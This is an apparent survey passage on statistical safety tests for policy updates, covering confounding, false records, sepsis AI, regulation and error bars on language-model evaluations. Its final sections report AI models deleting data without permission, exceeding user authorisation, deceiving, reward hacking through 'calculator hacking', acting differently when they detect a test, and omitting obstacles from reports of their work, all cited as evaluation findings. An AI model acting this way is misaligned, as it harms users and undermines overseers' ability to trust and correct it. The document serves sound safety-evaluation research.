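If the environment could change without limit, past performance would not predict future performance. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that limiting how fast the transition probabilities drift guarantees very little. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total shift of 0.001 per episode in the probabilities of the next state lets performance change by up to 0.38 per episode. After about 105 episodes, the permitted change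 covers the whole range of possible returns.

They assume instead that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, which a fixed set of functions such as sine and cosine waves can describe. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate in four steps:

1. For each past episode, use per-decision importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed at that time.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to a chosen future episode.
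3. Measure the uncertainty with a *wild bootstrap*, which flips the sign of each estimate's distance from the curve at random, refits the curve and repeats this many times.
4. Forecast the baseline's performance in the same way, and accept the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

Each of the two bounds gets half of δ. If the trend is a straight line and records arrive at a steady rate, forecasting the next episode takes four times as many records as a plain average for the same margin of error, because the forecast has four times the variance. Forecasting ahead by a tenth of the time the records cover takes about 5.3 times as many, and fitting a more flexible curve takes still more.

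Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a test that ignores change, using a simulated recommender system whose users' interests followed a seasonal cycle. The target was an error rate of 5%:

| Speed of change | Gain, ordinary test | Errors, ordinary test | Gain, SPIN | Errors, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 19.8% | 0.28 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 15.3% | 0.21 | 6.4% |
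| 3 | 0.07 | 11.9% | 0.18 | 6.6% |

The ordinary test made the most errors when change was slowest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the returns fluctuate more, which widens the confidence interval, so the test keeps the baseline more often. A user who assumes the environment changes too slowly to matter may therefore face the greatest risk. SPIN's drawback is that it loses about a quarter of the gain when nothing changes, as the first row shows.

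SPIN's error rate can exceed 5% because its intervals reach the stated confidence only as the number of episodes approaches infinity, and because it reuses test records. SPIN fits waves to performance, so a seasonal cycle suits it. The second experiment, on simulated diabetes treatment, is a harder test because performance need not follow a wave pattern exactly, but SPIN's error rate still stayed near the target.

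SPIN assumes that change is smooth, which excludes sudden changes such as damage to a robot or a new sensor. After one, the only sound course is to discard the older records and start collecting again. SPIN also assumes that the program's own actions don't cause the change, which is doubtful for a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes. Its guarantee covers one future episode, so a policy that stays in use needs fresh tests.

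### A behaviour policy that is unknown or wrongly logged

Importance sampling relies on the logged action probabilities, and small mistakes in them compound. In the 20-decision example, suppose the log gives 50% for the preferred action at every decision, but a forgotten fallback rule raised the true figure to 55%. The candidate takes this action 90% of the time, so the average ratio is

0.55 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 1.08

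instead of 1. Over 20 decisions, the error grows to 1.08²⁰, or about 4.7. If the return doesn't depend on the actions and the candidate's true performance is 0.20, the estimate converges to 0.93.

Averaging the ratio over the logged decisions is a quick way to catch this. With a correct log, the ratio at each decision has an expected value of exactly 1, whatever the candidate is. In the example, about 900 decisions, or 45 trajectories, are enough to put an average of 1.08 three standard errors above 1. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so repeating the check separately for the most common states is useful.

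Often the log contains no probabilities at all, because the decisions came from people. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from the records and give the estimate to SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline wherever records are few. If people chose an action in 12 of 40 recorded visits to a state, its estimated probability there is 30%. The guarantee becomes weaker in two ways. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where the user chooses δ′, and the margin ζ rises by

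[2R / (1 − γ)] × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of trajectories. For the 25-square gridworld with δ′ = 0.01, 10,000 trajectories add 5.0 to the margin, although no policy there can lose more than 0.4. Reducing the addition to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the records. A guarantee for a policy fixed in advance doesn't automatically extend to one fitted to the same data, so this step seems to need more argument than the paper gives.

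The experiments are more encouraging. In the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 data sets of each size and counted how many beat the true baseline. A neural network estimated the baseline from the recorded actions:

| Method | 3,000 steps, baseline known | 3,000 steps, baseline estimated | 10,000 steps, baseline known | 10,000 steps, baseline estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
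| SPIBB | 93% | 58% | 99% | 97% |
| Soft version | 99% | 76% | 100% | 99.6% |

When the baseline was unknown, this task therefore required up to about three times as much data. On the smaller data sets, copying the estimated baseline already gave an average return of only 1.47, compared with 2.27 for the true baseline. The thresholds were 1 and 3 pseudo-counts, far below any value supported by a proof. In small randomly generated problems, using the estimated baseline did not reduce average performance, but with few trajectories the worst runs performed clearly worse than the true baseline.

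Chandak and colleagues warn that using estimated probabilities in importance sampling can bias the result and raise the error rate. The better remedy is for the system to log its own probabilities from the start, which requires no extra data.

### Hidden causes

The recorded probabilities can be right on average and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a drug lowers every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill, but nobody writes it down, and they tend to give the drug to the milder cases:

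| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mild | 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| 300 severe | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All 600, as recorded | 300 | 180 (60%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |

An analyst sees only the last row. Half the patients received the drug, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate for treating everyone is 0.60. The doctors' current practice achieves 0.55. In reality, treating everyone would achieve 0.50 and treating nobody 0.60. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.59 for treating everyone, so the test accepts a policy that is worse than current practice. More records would only raise the bound towards 0.60.

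The ordinary calculation assumes that there is no unobserved *confounding*, meaning that among patients with the same recorded history, treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, say that this assumption almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown. Their examples of unrecorded information include illnesses missing from the hospital's files, conversations with patients, and data that automated systems in technology companies use but don't log.

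A *sensitivity bound* replaces the assumption with a limit, Γ (gamma), on the factor by which the hidden cause can change the odds of a treatment among patients with the same recorded history. In the example, the odds of receiving the drug are 2 to 1 for mild cases and 1 to 2 for severe ones, so the true factor is 4.

The records establish that 60% of the treated patients recovered. They don't establish how the untreated patients would have fared with the drug. If the hidden cause is as unfavourable as Γ permits, the share of them who would have recovered is

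0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4Γ).

Averaging this with the 60% gives the lower bound for treating everyone, before any allowance for sampling error. The bound is 0.60 with Γ = 1 (no hidden cause) and 0.44 with Γ = 4, which is correctly below the true 0.50. With Γ = 1.5 it is exactly 0.55, the same as current practice. So the conclusion that the drug helps holds only if the hidden cause changes the odds by less than a factor of 1.5. The analyst can ask the doctors whether a stronger influence than that is plausible.

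Dividing the whole estimate by Γ would be simpler, but the resulting bound falls below 0.55 once Γ reaches 1.09. Namkoong and colleagues extend the tighter calculation to longer episodes in which a hidden cause affects one known decision. In a simulation of sepsis, where the hidden cause affected the first decision about antibiotics, the true factor was 5. Their bounds ranked two treatment policies correctly up to a factor of 5.6, while the simpler bounds did so only up to 1.75.

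No such calculation helps much if the same hidden cause affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case in which a fair coin determines the reward, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the actions have no effect on it. Suppose the coin also influences the actions, so that at each step a certain action has a probability of 55% after heads and 45% after tails, a difference in odds of a factor of about 1.5. Among records in which that action occurs 20 times in a row, about 98% have the reward. A policy of always taking it therefore appears to earn 0.98 on average when it actually earns 0.50.

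*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives bounds for hidden causes that arise anew each period. It finds that existing bounds become extremely conservative when a hidden cause persists, as an undiagnosed heart condition would. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show how to approach the tightest possible bounds for problems of unlimited length by approximately solving a hard optimisation problem.

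More records shrink the sampling error in sensitivity bounds, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.44 remains as long as Γ is 4. Closing it requires either recording the hidden cause or randomizing some treatments. If 1,200 patients are randomized with equal probability, the roughly 600 who receive the drug form a direct trial with an error allowance of 0.05 at 95% confidence. That would settle the question, but it would also mean treating about 600 people under an untested policy.

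### A reward that leaves something out

A bound on a policy's performance covers only the recorded reward. Suppose a hospital rewards a policy for each patient who goes home within a week. A candidate policy raises the rate from 60% to 70% by discharging people too early, and readmissions double. The bound on the candidate's performance can still be valid, because the recorded reward doesn't include readmissions.

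If the user knows which harm the reward omits, a separate requirement can cover it. In the simulated diabetes treatment in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the algorithm had to show that new insulin settings would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. It began returning new settings frequently after roughly 100 to 150 days of data. The guarantee made this slightly later than the point at which an algorithm without the requirement began to act safely.

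A guarantee is harder to give when the user can't write down the right reward function. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown and colleagues bound a policy's performance using many possible reward functions. They start from 12 recorded plays of an Atari game, ranked from worst to best. A neural network reduces each screen to 64 numbers, and each possible reward function is a set of 64 weights on those numbers. The more closely a reward function reproduces the ranking, the more probable it is. The method draws 200,000 reward functions according to these probabilities and scores the candidate policy with each. The 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of the scores fall below.

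In the game Beam Rider, they tried the method on a policy that does nothing, which lets the game run for about 100,000 steps until it times out. Better plays in the ranking also tended to be longer, so many of the inferred reward functions gave points for survival:

| Policy in Beam Rider | Average predicted return | 95% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
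| Best trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |

Choosing by the average would have selected the useless policy, but using the bound ruled it out because the possible reward functions gave very different scores to such an unfamiliar way of playing.

In Breakout, the bound was too high for one policy and too low for another. A policy that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0, above the 0.5 of a weak policy that at least scored points. The best policy, with a true score of 401, had a bound of −370, because none of the ranked plays came close to its level. Brown and colleagues then added one play from each of these two policies to the ranking, which lowered the first bound to −13.5 and raised the second to 289. Two extra plays were enough, but they came from the two suspect policies, and someone had to watch and rank them.

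As with other Bayesian bounds, the 95% is a degree of belief, and here it depends on the model of how people rank plays. If the 64 numbers don't reflect a harm, none of the 200,000 reward functions can penalise it. The method also requires knowing what the candidate policy does in the game. Someone who has only another policy's records would have to estimate that too, which adds sampling error.

### A good average and a rare disaster

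A policy with a serious problem can pass a test based only on average return, even when the reward is correct. Suppose the baseline always has a return of 0.50. A candidate has a return of 0.60 in 999 trajectories out of 1,000, and in the remaining one the patient dies, for a return of 0, so its average return is 0.5994. After 600 direct trials, the 95% lower bound is about 0.55, and the candidate passes with a floor of 0.50. There is a 55% chance that no patient dies in those 600 trials, but about 1,000 would die in a million uses.

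The user could penalise a death more heavily. With a return of −100 for each death, the candidate's performance falls to 0.4994, just below the floor. However, returns then span 101 units instead of 1, and the data that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of that range, so the same allowance of 0.05 would require about 6 million trials.

Another option is to put a floor under the worst outcomes instead of the average. Ordinary importance-weighted returns can't provide this because the weighting corrects only their mean. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) therefore bounds the entire distribution of returns. The share of a candidate's trajectories with a return of at most x is itself an average,

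F(x) = expected value of w × (1 if the return is at most x, otherwise 0),

where w is the importance weight, so past records can be used to estimate it for every x. The method puts a band around the whole curve that holds everywhere at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The least favourable curve inside the band then gives bounds on the mean, any percentile and the CVaR, all valid together. These bounds often came close to earlier ones designed for the mean alone, or did better.

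Tail measures still miss a disaster rarer than the tail they describe. In the example, the candidate's fifth percentile is 0.60 and its mean over the worst 1% of trajectories is 0.54, both better than the baseline's 0.50. This tail mean, the CVaR, falls below 0.50 only for tails narrower than 0.6%. Bounding such a narrow tail with a confidence band around the whole cumulative distribution takes a lot of data. With direct trials, the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band is 0.05 wide after 600 trials, so it can't exclude a death rate of 5%. Excluding a rate of one in 1,000 would take 1.5 million trials.

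Counting deaths separately takes far fewer. If a policy causes death with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, if no death occurs in n trials, the death rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence. With no deaths, 600 trials give an upper limit of one in 200, and 3,000 trials give one in 1,000. A single death raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a limit of one in 1,000 would then require about 4,700 trials, planned from the start to allow for one death. A policy with a true death rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a death.

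The rule applies only to trials of the candidate itself. Three thousand baseline records without a death provide little evidence about a candidate that behaves differently. In the 20-decision example, 3,000 records probably contain no trajectory like those the candidate usually produces.

### False records

Hospital data may come from hastily written notes, and a faulty insulin pump can record wrong values for a whole morning. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied the worst case, in which someone adds the most damaging false trajectories possible. They used a small gridworld and a diabetes simulator, each with 1,500 genuine trajectories and a candidate policy about 0.07 worse than the baseline.

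With weighted importance sampling, one false trajectory was enough to make the bad candidate pass. This estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so a single record with an enormous weight can determine the estimate. Ordinary importance sampling failed after 49 false trajectories, about 3% of the data. Ozisik and Thomas caution that this doesn't make ordinary importance sampling more robust. Its bound started so far below the true value that raising it to the level required to pass took more false records.

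The Hoeffding formula reproduces the figure of 49 and shows that the number of false trajectories needed to break the guarantee grows only as the square root of the total. The guarantee can therefore fail at a lower error rate when the data set is larger. With 1.5 million genuine trajectories, about 1,500 false ones, or 0.1%, would be enough.

The Panacea algorithm defends against false data by capping the importance weights. The user states the largest number of false trajectories that the data might contain and the largest increase in the bound, α, that they may cause. A formula then gives the cap. For 1,500 genuine trajectories, up to 50 false ones and an α of 0.1, the cap for ordinary importance sampling is about 3. With ordinary importance sampling at that α, the bad candidate policy never passed the test in either the gridworld or the diabetes simulator, with up to about 150 false trajectories.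 With weighted importance sampling and an α of 0.01, the diabetes test failed after 65 false trajectories instead of one, and the gridworld test never failed. Setting α too high can remove this protection, as at an α of 1, where the diabetes test again failed after a single false trajectory.

In these experiments Panacea received the exact number of false trajectories, which a real user would have to guess, perhaps from known error rates in the software that processes the data. The cap also discards evidence from genuine trajectories. In the 20-decision example, if the return is only weakly related to the weight, a cap of 3 leaves only about 6% of the candidate's performance in the estimate, so the test would keep the baseline however good the candidate was. For short episodes, or for a candidate close to current practice, few weights exceed 3, so the cap discards little of this evidence.

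## Evidence asked for in medicine, regulation and language models

### A sepsis policy chosen from 500

In 2018, Komorowski and others published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. The program recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients and sorted each patient's condition at any moment into one of 750 states. The reward was survival for 90 days.

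In the 2018 paper, the researchers used weighted importance sampling to estimate the performance of 500 candidate models on held-out patients. They computed a 95% lower bound for each model with the bootstrap and chose the model with the highest bound. Choosing the highest of 500 bounds biases the chosen bound upward, so the researchers also needed fresh records, which they had in a second database with 80,257 patients.

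Evaluating a policy on fresh records corrects for a lucky choice among candidates, but it doesn't help if importance sampling can use only a few of the patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had described this problem some months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar policy on sepsis records, again with 750 states, and evaluated it on 3,855 other patients. In each state, the policy always recommended the same one of 25 dose combinations. A patient's importance weight was therefore zero unless the doctors gave the recommended combination every time.

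On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. Short stays are easier to match because they involve fewer decisions. If doctors pick the recommended treatment half the time, one patient in 16 matches over four decisions and one in 8,192 over thirteen. Even a direct trial on 25 patients would have an error allowance of 0.24 at 95% confidence under Hoeffding's inequality, which is larger than the death rate of 0.21 in these records. A policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched more patients, but still only 167.

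Unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all other policies, because it could use only patients who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

A model-based estimate varied less but was far too high. With a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death and a discount factor of 0.95 per interval, the doctors' policy was worth about 30. If nobody had died and stays had been equally long, the value would have been about 51. The model predicted about 70 for the learned policy, which would require no deaths and stays roughly half as long.

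Gottesman and colleagues also tested a popular informal check, which plots the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but this is weak support for the policy, since the curves looked much the same for random doses and for no treatment. The curves were similar because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot.

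### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimator keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates that policy. They denied that the same bias explains their own result, because the AI Clinician would recommend no drugs if it were copying the treatment of healthy patients, but on average it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also noted that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

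These are fair points, but they don't establish how many patients the estimate for the AI Clinician depends on. The reply instead reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. A 5% share may be enough to study a single decision, but over four decisions in a row it would leave about one matching patient in 160,000.

Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. The predicted death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce current practice, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

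They acknowledged that weighted importance sampling can be biased and can bias the bootstrap interval too. They defended using the two together as accurate enough for healthcare, citing Thomas and colleagues among others. However, in Thomas's own simulations, a similar combination had error rates well above 5% when records were few and the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy, which is the case a safety test in medicine most needs to catch.

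The two sides disagreed less about what should happen next. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they arrive. A randomized trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in the death rate from 22.5% to 19.5%, at a failure probability of 5% and a power of 80%.

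Such a trial would also measure how patients fare when doctors see the program's advice and decide whether to follow it, which the old records can't show. The policy in use would then be a mixture of the program's choices and the doctors', and a bound on the program's own policy doesn't cover that mixture. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* studied doctors' responses to AI advice with 24 patient scenarios, which can show how prescriptions change but not whether more patients survive. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues took up the same subject in October 2026 in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

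Prospective evidence on sepsis is stronger for programs that only warn of the disease. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one such program, TREWS, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. When doctors acted on an alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. The review calls this rare prospective evidence. But doctors may respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others, so hidden confounding could account for part of the difference. When outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning program, it detected 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

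### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The maker of a medical device in the United States usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change, which is awkward for software that the maker intends to keep improving. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews planned changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

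Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: a description of the intended changes; an account of how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them; and an assessment of their effects. The second part is the closest to an acceptance test, because the manufacturer commits to criteria for an update before the update exists. If the update doesn't meet those criteria, the old version stays in use.

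The guidance sets no general confidence level or sample size. Manufacturers propose their own criteria, and the FDA judges whether those criteria suit the device. This flexibility is reasonable, since a program that measures bone density and one that doses insulin can do very different amounts of harm. But it means a hospital can't look up a standard failure probability for an approved plan.

A manufacturer could write the methods described earlier into such a plan. The plan would state the performance floor, δ, the number of fresh records for each test and the rule for keeping the old version. It would also have to divide δ among the planned updates. With quarterly updates for five years, a total δ of 0.05 leaves 0.0025 for each update.

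### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or students. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. For example, when a hiring program rejects applicants, their job performance is never observed, so the program's later training data cover only the applicants it accepted. This is the problem of missing actions in off-policy evaluation.

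Under Article 43, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Like the FDA's approach, this requires the provider to define the permitted changes before making them.

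Neither article prescribes a confidence level or a sample size. A provider can declare an accuracy of 90% after testing 50 cases or 50,000. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 cases and about 0.3 points with 50,000, but Article 15 does not require the provider to declare it. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

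### Error bars on a language model's score

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Companies use reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that earn a high reward. Before releasing a new version, they usually test it on fixed sets of questions. The score is an average over a sample of questions, so it has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores and treat an evaluation as an experiment.

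The simplest standard error is s/√n, as in the t-test, with each question's score as one observation. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%.

This assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests instead contain groups of related questions, such as ten about the same passage. A *clustered* standard error allows for this:

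SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from the average score)² ).

If the 1,000 questions are about 100 passages, and the model gets either all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error rises from 1.3 to 4.0 points. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but the effect can be as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites Miller as reporting clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones. The same correction applies when a model answers each question several times.

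For an update, the important quantity is the difference between two versions. If both answer the same questions, a *paired* comparison takes the difference on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. Suppose the new version answers 820 questions correctly, against 800 for the old one:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
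| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives the 2-point gain a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the new version might be worse. Pairing the scores by question reduces the margin to 1.7 points, because the 920 questions on which the versions agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain is then about 0.5 points, so the update would pass a test that requires it to perform at least as well as the old version. If the questions come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the per-question differences.

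*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the scores are otherwise unbiased and roughly normal, an interval labelled 95% then contains the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

### The intervals in one system card

AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports statistical uncertainty for only some results. It gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and notes that a decline on one image test is not statistically significant. The text gives other important comparisons as percentages or counts without error bars.

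OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had each model write a new ending. A monitoring program then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is quite uncertain. A paired interval might be narrower, but calculating it requires knowing how many tasks produced flags for both models.

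The monitor recorded no cases in its most serious category for either model. If the monitor would catch every case and the simulation resembles real use, then by the rule of three the rate is below about one in 18,000 at 95% confidence. The 95% does not account for the chance that either assumption is wrong.

### Fresh runs instead of old records

Komorowski and colleagues could not go back and give past patients new treatments, but OpenAI could run Astra on old tasks. Simulated replies harm nobody, so there is no need to estimate Astra's performance by reweighting an earlier model's replies.

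Reweighting old replies would also be impractical for long texts. Suppose a new model differs only slightly from the old one, with a mean squared probability ratio of 1.01 for each piece of text, where 1 would mean no difference. Over 1,000 pieces the ratio compounds to about 21,000, roughly the same as in the 20-decision example, so it would take about 21,000 old replies to match one reply from the new model. Replies from the new model need no reweighting, so each counts once and the ordinary standard errors apply.

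Fresh runs have their own sources of error. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured some of them in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, generated the next reply with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they counted the same kinds in real use. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

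For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the 13 cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual tests were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

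The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward without properly doing the task. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since two cases in 100,000 simulated replies, for example, would give a 95% upper limit of 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently than they do in ChatGPT. If the environment had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

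A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such signs left the reduction in serious flags at about 57%. This is reassuring, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

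Old records don't have this weakness, because the patients and doctors in them were not responding to a test of the candidate policy. However, the candidate never acted in those records, and the main problems in computing a confidence bound from them are scarce matching trajectories and hidden causes. A bound from fresh runs, by contrast, can be narrow and still describe a situation that users will never meet.

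### The release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

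According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Setting a separate floor for each kind of behaviour, as the Seldonian methods do, keeps gains in persistence from outweighing failures to stay within bounds.

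The outcome was the same as in a failed acceptance test, but the evidence behind it is much harder to assess. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but does not name them. None of these three accounts gives a score, the number of test runs or a confidence level.

Those numbers would affect how to read the decision. If a company ran 40 evaluations on two equally safe models and tested each for a decline at the 5% level, it would expect two apparent declines by chance. The reported problems may have been far too large to be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the tests showed that the model was worse than the standard or only failed to show that it was good enough. A method that requires proof before deployment would keep the old model in either case, but the company would need a different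 model in the first case and might need only more testing in the second.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released the model anyway. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so a decline there evidently doesn't block a release by itself, and OpenAI may be allowing some margin. An outsider would need to know the size of that margin and the confidence level of the test to check whether the decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 followed the same rule.
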